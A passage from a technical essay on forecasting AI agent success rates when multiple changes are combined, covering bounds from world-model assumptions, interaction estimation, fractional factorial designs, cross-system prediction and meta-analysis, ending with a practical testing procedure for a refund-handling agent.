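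An agent may also learn that something has changed without learning how. Theorem 3 shows that the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. She can infer a little more if the agent knows the makeup of the new population. For example, when the medical AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1 instead of 40%, the lower limits for patients with Z = 1 are −0.55 and −1.

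The assumptions about world models and utility are needed only to predict the agent's choice. The ranges for each decision's success rate also hold for the real environment, whatever the agent believes, as long as the records are accurate. An evaluator who wants to know how often refunds will succeed under both enforced conditions can use the 60–70% range without any theory of the agent.

### Do current models fit the assumptions?

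*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides part of the theoretical case for world models. It proves that if an agent performs well under a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact. If it falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that a general agent must learn a world model.

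These results depend on strong assumptions. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome by changing the environment. These assumptions fit classifying an image but not working through a customer's account step by step. The more serious assumption is that the agent performs well after the changes. An evaluator can't take that for granted, since it is much of what she wants to find out.

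Direct evidence on language models comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. The cases concerned screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For the most capable of the nine models, a belief inferred from some answers ranked the other answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

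Smolin and Wilder also described the same payoffs in different ways. For example, a bet at two to one calls for the same choice as an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often placed the bet only at a higher confidence than they needed under the instruction, but the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly didn't. This is good evidence that capable models act on fairly coherent beliefs when they make one decision with stated payoffs, though Smolin and Wilder didn't test longer tasks.

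Even then, the belief may belong to a single run rather than to the model as a whole. Grounding assumes that each agent has one set of beliefs, but when two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they followed.

It is more doubtful that the observer knows the utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted about 94% of its other choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's high-ranked outcome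 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the model to do well, judges preferred its work 76.8% of the time.

The models wrote worse when the promised cause was harmful, so they didn't ignore the promise altogether, though they may not have believed in the sponsor. An evaluator who used the fitted ranking as the agent's utility would have wrongly predicted a difference in effort.

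Accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict new ones accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. The theorems of Bellot and colleagues require a single set of mechanisms that stays fixed when one variable changes, and a system like this lacks one even though it is accurate where it was trained. The result is a reason for caution about inferring a world model from good performance, but the model was small and specialized, so it doesn't establish that large language models have the same flaw.

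Bellot and colleagues show how to weaken some assumptions. In the medical example, the lower limits on the preference gap change as follows:

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs may be off by up to 10 percentage points | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |

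The estimates in the second row come from random search, which can miss the worst case. The exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9. If nothing links the proxy to the measured outcome, both limits fall to −1.

They also allow for an agent that notices a difference between two decisions only if it is larger than some threshold. The observer can then rule out a decision only if the gap is above that threshold. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) likewise treats exact maximization as possibly too strict and considers agents that choose with some randomness. Such an agent rarely makes an unattractive decision, but those rare decisions can still matter if it faces the choice thousands of times a day.

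The assumptions are therefore most plausible for a capable model that makes a single decision with payoffs spelled out in the prompt, and least plausible for an agent on a long task. Bellot and colleagues warn that their limits may be unreliable where feedback matters, and such an agent gets feedback from each action before taking the next. They also note that a developer may train a system never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility.

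### Bounds when the setting changes too

A selection diagram, which marks where two settings may differ, sometimes doesn't determine the result in the target setting. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, calculate the worst result that remains possible. Their main application is the error rate of a classifier, and the method has four steps:

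1. **List the possible responses.** If an on/off variable X affects an on/off variable Y, then Y can respond in only four ways: always on, always off, the same as X, or the opposite of X. With the two values of X itself, this makes eight types of case, however complicated the hidden causes are.
2. **Match the data.** In each source setting, the shares of the types must reproduce the observed results.
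3. **Match the mechanisms.** If the diagram shows that Y responds to X in the same way in two settings, the shares of the four responses must be equal in both.
4. **Search for the worst target.** Among all the shares that remain, find those that give the highest error in the target setting.

In one example, a classifier always predicts the opposite of X. Its error rate is 11% in a source that shares Y's mechanism with the target and 6% in a source that shares X's. The highest error rate it could have in a target compatible with both sources is about 18%. Finding this maximum is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly.

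The same approach gives the limits on the missing cell. Each request has 16 possible patterns of success and failure across the four combinations of instructions and search. If all 16 are allowed, the missing cell can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Excluding the patterns in which an addition causes a failure leaves six and narrows the range to 55% to 100%. Also excluding requests that succeed only with both additions narrows it to 55% to 65%. A computer can do the same calculation for more interventions, or when the assumptions cover only some of them.

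The number of types grows very quickly, so for larger problems Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks instead of the list. They first estimate the parts of the problem that carry over from a source, then search only over the rest. In one simulation, two classifiers both had error rates of 5% or less in the two source settings, but their worst-case error rates were about 5% and 90%. The classifier with the higher worst-case error relied on a feature whose mechanism could change. The guarantee holds only if the diagram is correct.

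Lanners, Rudin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Fusion for Partial Identification of Causal Effects*, bound the average effect of a treatment by combining a randomized trial with observational data. Analysts usually assume either that the observational data have no unmeasured confounding or that similar people would have the same average outcomes in both studies. Lanners and colleagues allow both assumptions to fail by limited amounts, which the evaluator chooses:

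- **ρ** limits the proportional difference in average outcome, under the same treatment, between people who chose that treatment and people who didn't.
- **γ** limits the proportional difference between people in the observational data and similar people in the trial.

Suppose an optional prompt rule gives a 70% success rate in a randomized trial. Half of the company's other customers have switched it on, and the agent succeeds for 80% of them. With ρ = 0.1, the agent would succeed for between 72% and 88% of the remaining half if they also had the rule, so the rate across all of these other customers would be between 76% and 84%. With γ = 0.1, the trial result implies a rate between 63% and 77%. Together, the two limits leave 76% to 77%. With γ = 0.05, the trial result implies at most 73.5%, so the ranges no longer overlap and at least one of the chosen limits must be too small.

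Lanners and colleagues bound the treatment's effect by doing this for each treatment, including the people in the trial, and subtracting. They repeat the calculation over a grid of values for ρ and γ and mark the boundary, called a *breakdown frontier*, where the effect stops being clearly positive or negative. In Project STAR, the school experiment on class sizes, they found that the conclusions held even when both assumptions were violated at once.

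A release team could draw the same kind of frontier for its two uncertainties, the interaction and the change of setting. In the earlier example, the search tool added 10 points in its separate test. An interaction of −6 would leave a gain of 4 points, and losing half of the tool's effect in deployment would leave a gain of 5. If both happened, adding the tool would lower the success rate by 1 point, even though checking either problem alone would have supported shipping it.

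## Which combinations should be tested, and with how much data?

When bounds are too wide for a decision, an evaluator can narrow them with a stronger assumption or run a joint test. Prediction can save money by reusing results she already has, but the savings are limited because a forecast built from several noisy results is less precise than one direct measurement.

### The precision of a forecast

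Suppose an evaluator runs 200 independent trials in each cell of a two-by-two table, and every rate is near 50%. The standard error of one cell is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. Variances add up whether she adds the results or subtracts them, so:

| Quantity | Cells used | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rate, measured directly | 1 | 3.5 | ±7 |
| Combined rate, by adding the effects | 3 | 6.1 | ±12 |
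| Interaction | 4 | 7.1 | ±14 |

The forecast has a standard error of 6.1 points even if the effects add up exactly. To match the precision of the direct test, which takes 200 trials, she would need 600 trials in each of three cells, or 1,800 in total. Prediction therefore saves money only if the separate results already exist or if she can use them for many forecasts.

Forecasts for larger combinations are much noisier. The forecast for ten interventions together adds the ten separate results and subtracts the baseline nine times, which gives a standard error of 34 points. Giving the baseline nine times as many trials as each intervention, without changing the total number of trials, lowers this to 20 points, which is still far too imprecise for most decisions.

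Interactions are also hard to measure. In a balanced experiment, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect (Gelman, 2023, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, so the same statistical power takes 4² = 16 times as much data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect then has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

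The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. That factor is too high for the stronger office agents in ClawsBench, whose interactions were about as large as the separate effects. But estimating an interaction to within 5 points still takes about 1,540 independent trials per cell. To decide whether to ship both changes, an evaluator usually needs only the combined rate, which she can measure in one cell.

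### Running the same tasks in every cell

These figures assume that each cell uses different tasks. If all four cells use the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels, because a task that is equally hard in every cell adds nothing to the interaction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between two systems on each question and basing the standard error on those differences. The same method works for an interaction, which the evaluator calculates for each task and then averages.

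Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a useful rule of thumb. On many evaluations, the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions is about the same as the variance of one model's score. With separate sets of questions it would be twice as large. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. If the same correlation holds between all four cells, the standard errors become:

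| Quantity | Different tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rate, measured directly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Combined rate, by adding the effects | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Interaction | 7.1 | 5.0 |

The interval for the interaction narrows from ±14 to ±10 points without extra data. The direct test doesn't become more precise, because it doesn't involve subtracting one result from another.

Running each task several times and averaging the results can help even more. Wang separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which comes from the evaluator's choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise, but this is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. For two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect is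 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Pairing and repeated runs together reduce it to between 2 and 4 points.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. An evaluator who writes ten test conversations about each of 20 customer accounts has a similar problem. Miller also warns against reducing noise by making the model's answers less random, since this changes the behavior under study.

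*Beneath the Surface* (2026) shows the precision that shared tasks can give. It splits revisions to agent harnesses into two components each and reports intervals for the interactions, based on paired tasks. Two of the interactions were 0.0 points (95% interval −4.5 to 4.9) and +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2). Two others were −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) and −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6). With intervals of about 5 points either side, a test can detect a serious conflict but can't rule out a small one.

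### Testing a fraction of the combinations

A *fractional factorial design* uses a balanced selection of the possible combinations, so that every trial contributes to several comparisons. Suppose three changes await release: a page of instructions (A), a new name for the search tool in the prompt (B), and the same new name in the harness (C). One half-fraction of the eight combinations consists of each change alone and all three together. The table gives invented success rates for two agents:

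| Changes on | Agent helped by the instructions | Agent confused by mismatched names | In the half-fraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | No |
| A | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| B | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| C | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A and B | 60% | 50% | No |
| A and C | 60% | 50% | No |
| B and C | 50% | 60% | No |
| All three | 60% | 60% | Yes |

In each of the four tested cells, the two agents score the same. Each averages 60% with the instructions and 50% without them, so the instructions appear to add 10 points. But the instructions have no effect on the agent that does worse when the prompt and the harness use different names for the tool. It appears to benefit from them because, in the half-fraction, the names match whenever the instructions are on and differ whenever they are off.

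If we code each change as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, then A × B × C = +1 in all four tested cells, so A always equals B × C. The main effect of A is therefore indistinguishable from the interaction between B and C. The same is true of the main effect of B and the interaction between A and C, and of the main effect of C and the interaction between A and B. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. More trials in the same four cells would not separate them.

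Testing the baseline as well would distinguish these two agents, because their success rates with no changes are 50% and 60%. The five cells would then be the usual one-at-a-time tests plus the full combination, but they still wouldn't show which pair was responsible for an interaction.

Half-fractions work better with more factors. With five, an evaluator can run the 16 of 32 combinations in which the product of the five codes is +1. Each main effect is then aliased with the interaction among the other four factors, and each pair interaction with the interaction among the other three. If those larger interactions are negligible, she can estimate all five main effects and all ten pair interactions. With 200 independent trials per cell and rates near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points for a main effect and 3.5 for a pair interaction. If she used the same 3,200 trials to test the factors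 one at a time, the standard error for each separate effect would be 3.1 points, and she would learn nothing about interactions.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. Sengupta trained each of the 16 versions twice, with different random seeds, and measured its loss, the error in predicting the next token. The largest gains mostly added up when the changes were combined. Splitting parts of the network into specialized "experts" lowered the loss by 0.098 on average, and a different training algorithm lowered it by 0.051. Six of the ten interactions between pairs of changes exceeded the margin for noise, but all were small. In the largest, one change altered another's benefit by about 0.024.

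Sengupta also trained the plain model, which was not among the 16 versions. This allows a test of the assumption about larger interactions, and repeating the 16 versions could not have tested it. The published main effects and pair interactions imply that one of the changes, an attention gate, would raise the plain model's loss by about 0.001, but it lowered the loss by 0.019. The discrepancy is about four times its standard error, so interactions among three or more changes probably matter here, although the comparison comes from a single seed.

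Other AI researchers have used or proposed similar designs. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) contains a plan to test 16 of the 32 combinations of five coding-agent extensions, including a permission gate and a to-do list. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* reports tests of eight of the 16 combinations of four components. In that design, pairs are aliased with other pairs, so an apparent interaction between two components could be due to the interaction between the other two. The experimenters also tested the combination they predicted from the main effects would be best, which was not among those eight.

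With many changes to combine, an evaluator may have to settle for testing every pair together at least once. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related rule to choose harnesses for training agents, requiring every pair of component settings to appear equally often. For ten on/off changes, 12 well-chosen configurations are enough to meet this requirement, with each pair on together in three of them. This design is good for finding combinations that fail badly, but its estimates of the main effects are partly mixed with the pair interactions.

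### How often do interactions matter?

Fractional designs rely on regularities that experimenters expect in most systems. Few of the possible effects are large. Single factors matter more often than pairs, and pairs more often than triples. Two factors are also more likely to interact if each has a large effect of its own. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, quantified such regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. These regularities are tendencies, so they can help an evaluator choose which pairs to test but can't show that a particular pair doesn't interact.

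The evidence from AI systems is mixed. The office agents fit the pattern, since their very large interactions occurred between additions with very large separate effects. Sengupta's experiment fits it in part, because the main effects of the most useful changes were much larger than any pair interaction. But *Beneath the Surface* reports two components that lowered a coding agent's reliability score from 69.9 to 69.1 and 68.0 when tested alone, but raised it to 72.6 together, an interaction of +5.4 points. Anyone who kept only the changes that helped in separate tests would have discarded both.

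Even when interactions exist, an evaluator may not have enough data to use them in forecasts. In *More Is Not Always Better*, adding all ten pairwise interactions to the additive model of the smaller Llama agent meant fitting 16 parameters to 32 scores. The model with interactions predicted left-out combinations no better than the one with main effects alone. With 100 questions per combination, many of the estimated interactions were probably noise.

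### Filling in the gaps from other systems

An evaluator who can't test every combination on one system may have joint results from others. Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar (2023), in *Synthetic Combinations*, show how to use them. Their method predicts the result for each of N units under each of the 2^p combinations of p interventions. A unit could be a patient, a customer or, in this setting, an agent. The method makes two main assumptions:

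- **Sparsity.** Any table of results can be written as a constant plus a term for each intervention, each pair, each triple and so on. For each unit, at most s of these terms are nonzero.
- **Low rank.** The units' response patterns are all mixtures of r basic patterns, where r is small.

The method first chooses *donor* units, which have results for many different combinations. For each donor, it fits a regression that favors few nonzero terms and predicts the untested combinations. It then expresses every other unit as a weighted mixture of the donors. With invented success rates, the second step might look like this:

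| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First donor | 20% | 40% | 30% | 42% |
| Second donor | 40% | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| New agent | 30% | 50% | 40% | **48%, predicted** |

Giving each donor a weight of one half reproduces all three measured results for the new agent, so the method predicts 48%, the average of 42% and 54%. Adding the new agent's separate effects would give 60%. The forecast is 12 points lower because the donors had interactions of −8 and −16 points, which average −12.

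Sharing information across both units and combinations reduces the number of results required. With N = 50 units, p = 20 interventions and s = 10 nonzero terms, that number grows roughly as N + s²p, which is 2,050. Fitting each unit separately requires N × s²p, or 100,000, and using only the similarity between units requires N + 2^p, or more than a million. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on r, so they are useful for comparing how the methods scale but not for choosing how many trials to run.

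Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of sets of movies, where it beat methods that used only one of the two assumptions. They advise checking each unit by cross-validation, which means hiding some of its known results and predicting them from the rest. If the errors are large, they recommend making no predictions for that unit until there is more data.

Whether AI systems meet the low-rank assumption depends on what varies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23% of the table. A method based on two underlying factors predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. This is good evidence that models' overall abilities have a simple structure. But that error is as large as many intervention effects, and similar overall abilities don't imply similar interactions. Adding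 reflection to tool use lowered the smaller Llama agent's score and raised the larger one's by the same amount, so either would have been a poor donor for the other.

*N²* (2025) applies a related approach to 15 models, 57 tasks and 100 prompts, filling in each missing combination from similar models and tasks. It also finds, across several kinds of data, that accuracy depends strongly on which entries are missing. This matters for interventions because developers tend to test combinations they already expect to work.

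Some of the evidence on sparsity comes from methods that hide parts of a language model's input and measure how the output changes. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that few interactions matter, so it can search among about 1,000 parts of an input, but it still needs tens of thousands of model calls. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes that when several parts of an input interact, smaller groups of them usually do too. A fitted model that included interactions reproduced the outputs about 20% more faithfully than one that treated each part separately. These results make sparsity plausible for lines in a prompt. However, making thousands of calls is practical only when each is short and can be scored automatically, which is rarely true of long agent tasks.

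### Combining an archive of tests

A company's past tests may have compared different configurations. One team may have tested the confirmation rule against no changes, while another added the rule to an agent that already had the refund tool. Medical researchers combine trials of this kind with *component network meta-analysis*. The additive version assumes that each component has one effect and that a combination's effect is the sum of its components' effects. A component shared by two treatments cancels out when they are compared, so a trial of A + B against A provides information about B. The interaction version adds a term for each chosen pair of components.

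Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer (2019), in *Network meta-analysis of multicomponent interventions*, applied both versions to 93 trials of depression treatments. They added effects on the log-odds scale, which means multiplying odds ratios. Two combinations show the benefits and risks:

| Treatment, compared with placebo | Treated as its own intervention | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| SSRI (a common antidepressant) | 1.71 | 1.69 |
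| Cognitive behavioral therapy | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Both | 30.86 (4.94–192.81) | 3.91 (2.32–6.59) |
| Problem-solving therapy | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Problem-solving therapy and SSRI | 1.54 (0.66–3.59) | 2.32 (1.52–3.53) |

The odds ratio of 30.86 came from one trial with 34 patients. The additive model reduced it to 2.31 × 1.69 = 3.91, which is much more believable. But the same model made the combination of problem-solving therapy and an SSRI look clearly effective. The only trial of that pair found no significant benefit over either treatment alone. The narrow interval depends on the assumption that the effects are additive.

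A test of additivity across all three combinations gave a P-value of 0.08. Rücker and colleagues concluded that the additive model described the data quite well, but so few patients received combined treatments that the test could easily have missed an interaction.

*Model selection for component network meta-analysis in connected and disconnected networks* (Petropoulou, Rücker and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on simulated trials. The method performed well when additivity held and a chain of direct comparisons linked all the treatments. When trials form separate groups linked only by shared components, the paper recommends the additive model only where there are strong clinical reasons to expect additivity. This is a reason to include a common reference configuration in every AI test, so that later analysts don't have to assume additivity just to link the results.

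Analysts should also choose in advance which interactions to include. If they test every interaction and drop those that aren't significant, the final model will omit real interactions that the data were too noisy to detect, and its intervals will be too narrow.

### A testing procedure

Suppose the refund company has six changes: a confirmation rule, a tone guide, a page of refund instructions, a refund cap, a check on account numbers and a policy search tool. It could test them as follows:

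1. **List every intervention.** The list should include changes that seem harmless, such as the tone guide, and the order of any fine-tuning steps. The evaluation setting should match deployment. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of 66 pairings of models and harnesses, concludes that the pairing is the practical unit to evaluate, because the ranking of models depended on the harness and the task. It ran each task only once, so some of those differences may be noise.
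2. **Mark the pairs most likely to interact.** These are pairs that provide the same information, prevent the same failures, push a score towards the same ceiling or alter the same weights. A prompt written to correct the side effects of another change also belongs with that change. Here, the company marks instructions with search, rule with cap, and rule with instructions.
3. **Test the marked pairs and the exact deployment configuration.** With the baseline and the six separate tests, this makes 11 cells. All of them should use the same tasks.
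4. **Predict other combinations from the nearest measured one.** To forecast the system without the tone guide, the evaluator starts from the result with all six changes and subtracts the guide's separate effect. This uses three cells, while adding up the five remaining effects from the baseline uses six and counts the baseline four times. She can also add the measured interactions for marked pairs or combine whole groups.
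5. **Hold out some joint cells to score the forecasts.** The company chooses four more combinations that it might plausibly ship, writes down the forecasts and then runs the tests.
6. **Report the forecast with its conditions.** These are the full configuration, the scale on which effects combine, the interactions assumed to be zero and the errors in the held-out cells.

The procedure uses 15 of the 64 combinations. With 200 tasks, that is 3,000 runs instead of 12,800.

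The held-out errors include noise in both the forecast and the measurement. Suppose the root-mean-square error is 8 points, and noise alone would produce 5. The error due to the assumptions is then √(8² − 5²) ≈ 6 points. An estimate from four cells is rough, but it is a better guide to the next forecast's error than the statistical interval, which ignores errors in the assumptions.

If the company uses the results to choose the best configuration, it should test the winner again on new tasks. Among 16 equally good configurations with independent standard errors of 3.5 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average.

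### Why not always test the final system?

A direct test of the system that will ship is better than a forecast when the configuration is settled, it is practical to run enough trials, and the outcome is common enough to measure. It is more precise and requires no assumption about how the interventions interact, which is why the procedure includes the exact deployment configuration.

A company often has to choose among many possible final systems, and testing them all may cost too much. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) notes that pairing 43 coding-agent frameworks with every available language model would require thousands of runs. It instead uses existing results to compare many models in one framework and three models across several frameworks. Forecasts can narrow the options to a few candidates for direct testing.

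Rare outcomes require more trials. If 200 trials of the final system produce no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 trials with no harm.

Separate tests can help when a rare outcome requires several failures that are each more common. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 1% of harmful actions. Testing each on 2,000 harmful actions would produce about 20 misses, enough for a rough estimate. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 1 action in 10,000, but a correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 11 in 10,000. To check for correlation, the evaluator can run the second safeguard on the 20 actions that the first one missed. It has an 82% chance of catching all of them if the misses are independent, but would miss about two on average if the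 correlation is 0.1. With only 20 actions, one miss would be ambiguous, but several would be strong evidence against independence. This joint test can be small because the combination can fail only on actions that the first safeguard misses. It does assume that the first safeguard doesn't change the second one's input.

The final system also usually keeps changing. A joint test in March doesn't cover a tool that another team adds in April, and if the system gets worse, the test doesn't show which change to withdraw. Removing one change at a time from the deployed system, as Anthropic did with the lines of its Claude Code prompt, measures each change's effect in the combination that customers use. The deployed system can also serve as the baseline for new changes. If two teams each test their next change on it, the only untested interaction in a forecast for both is the one between those two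 changes, however many earlier changes the system already contains.
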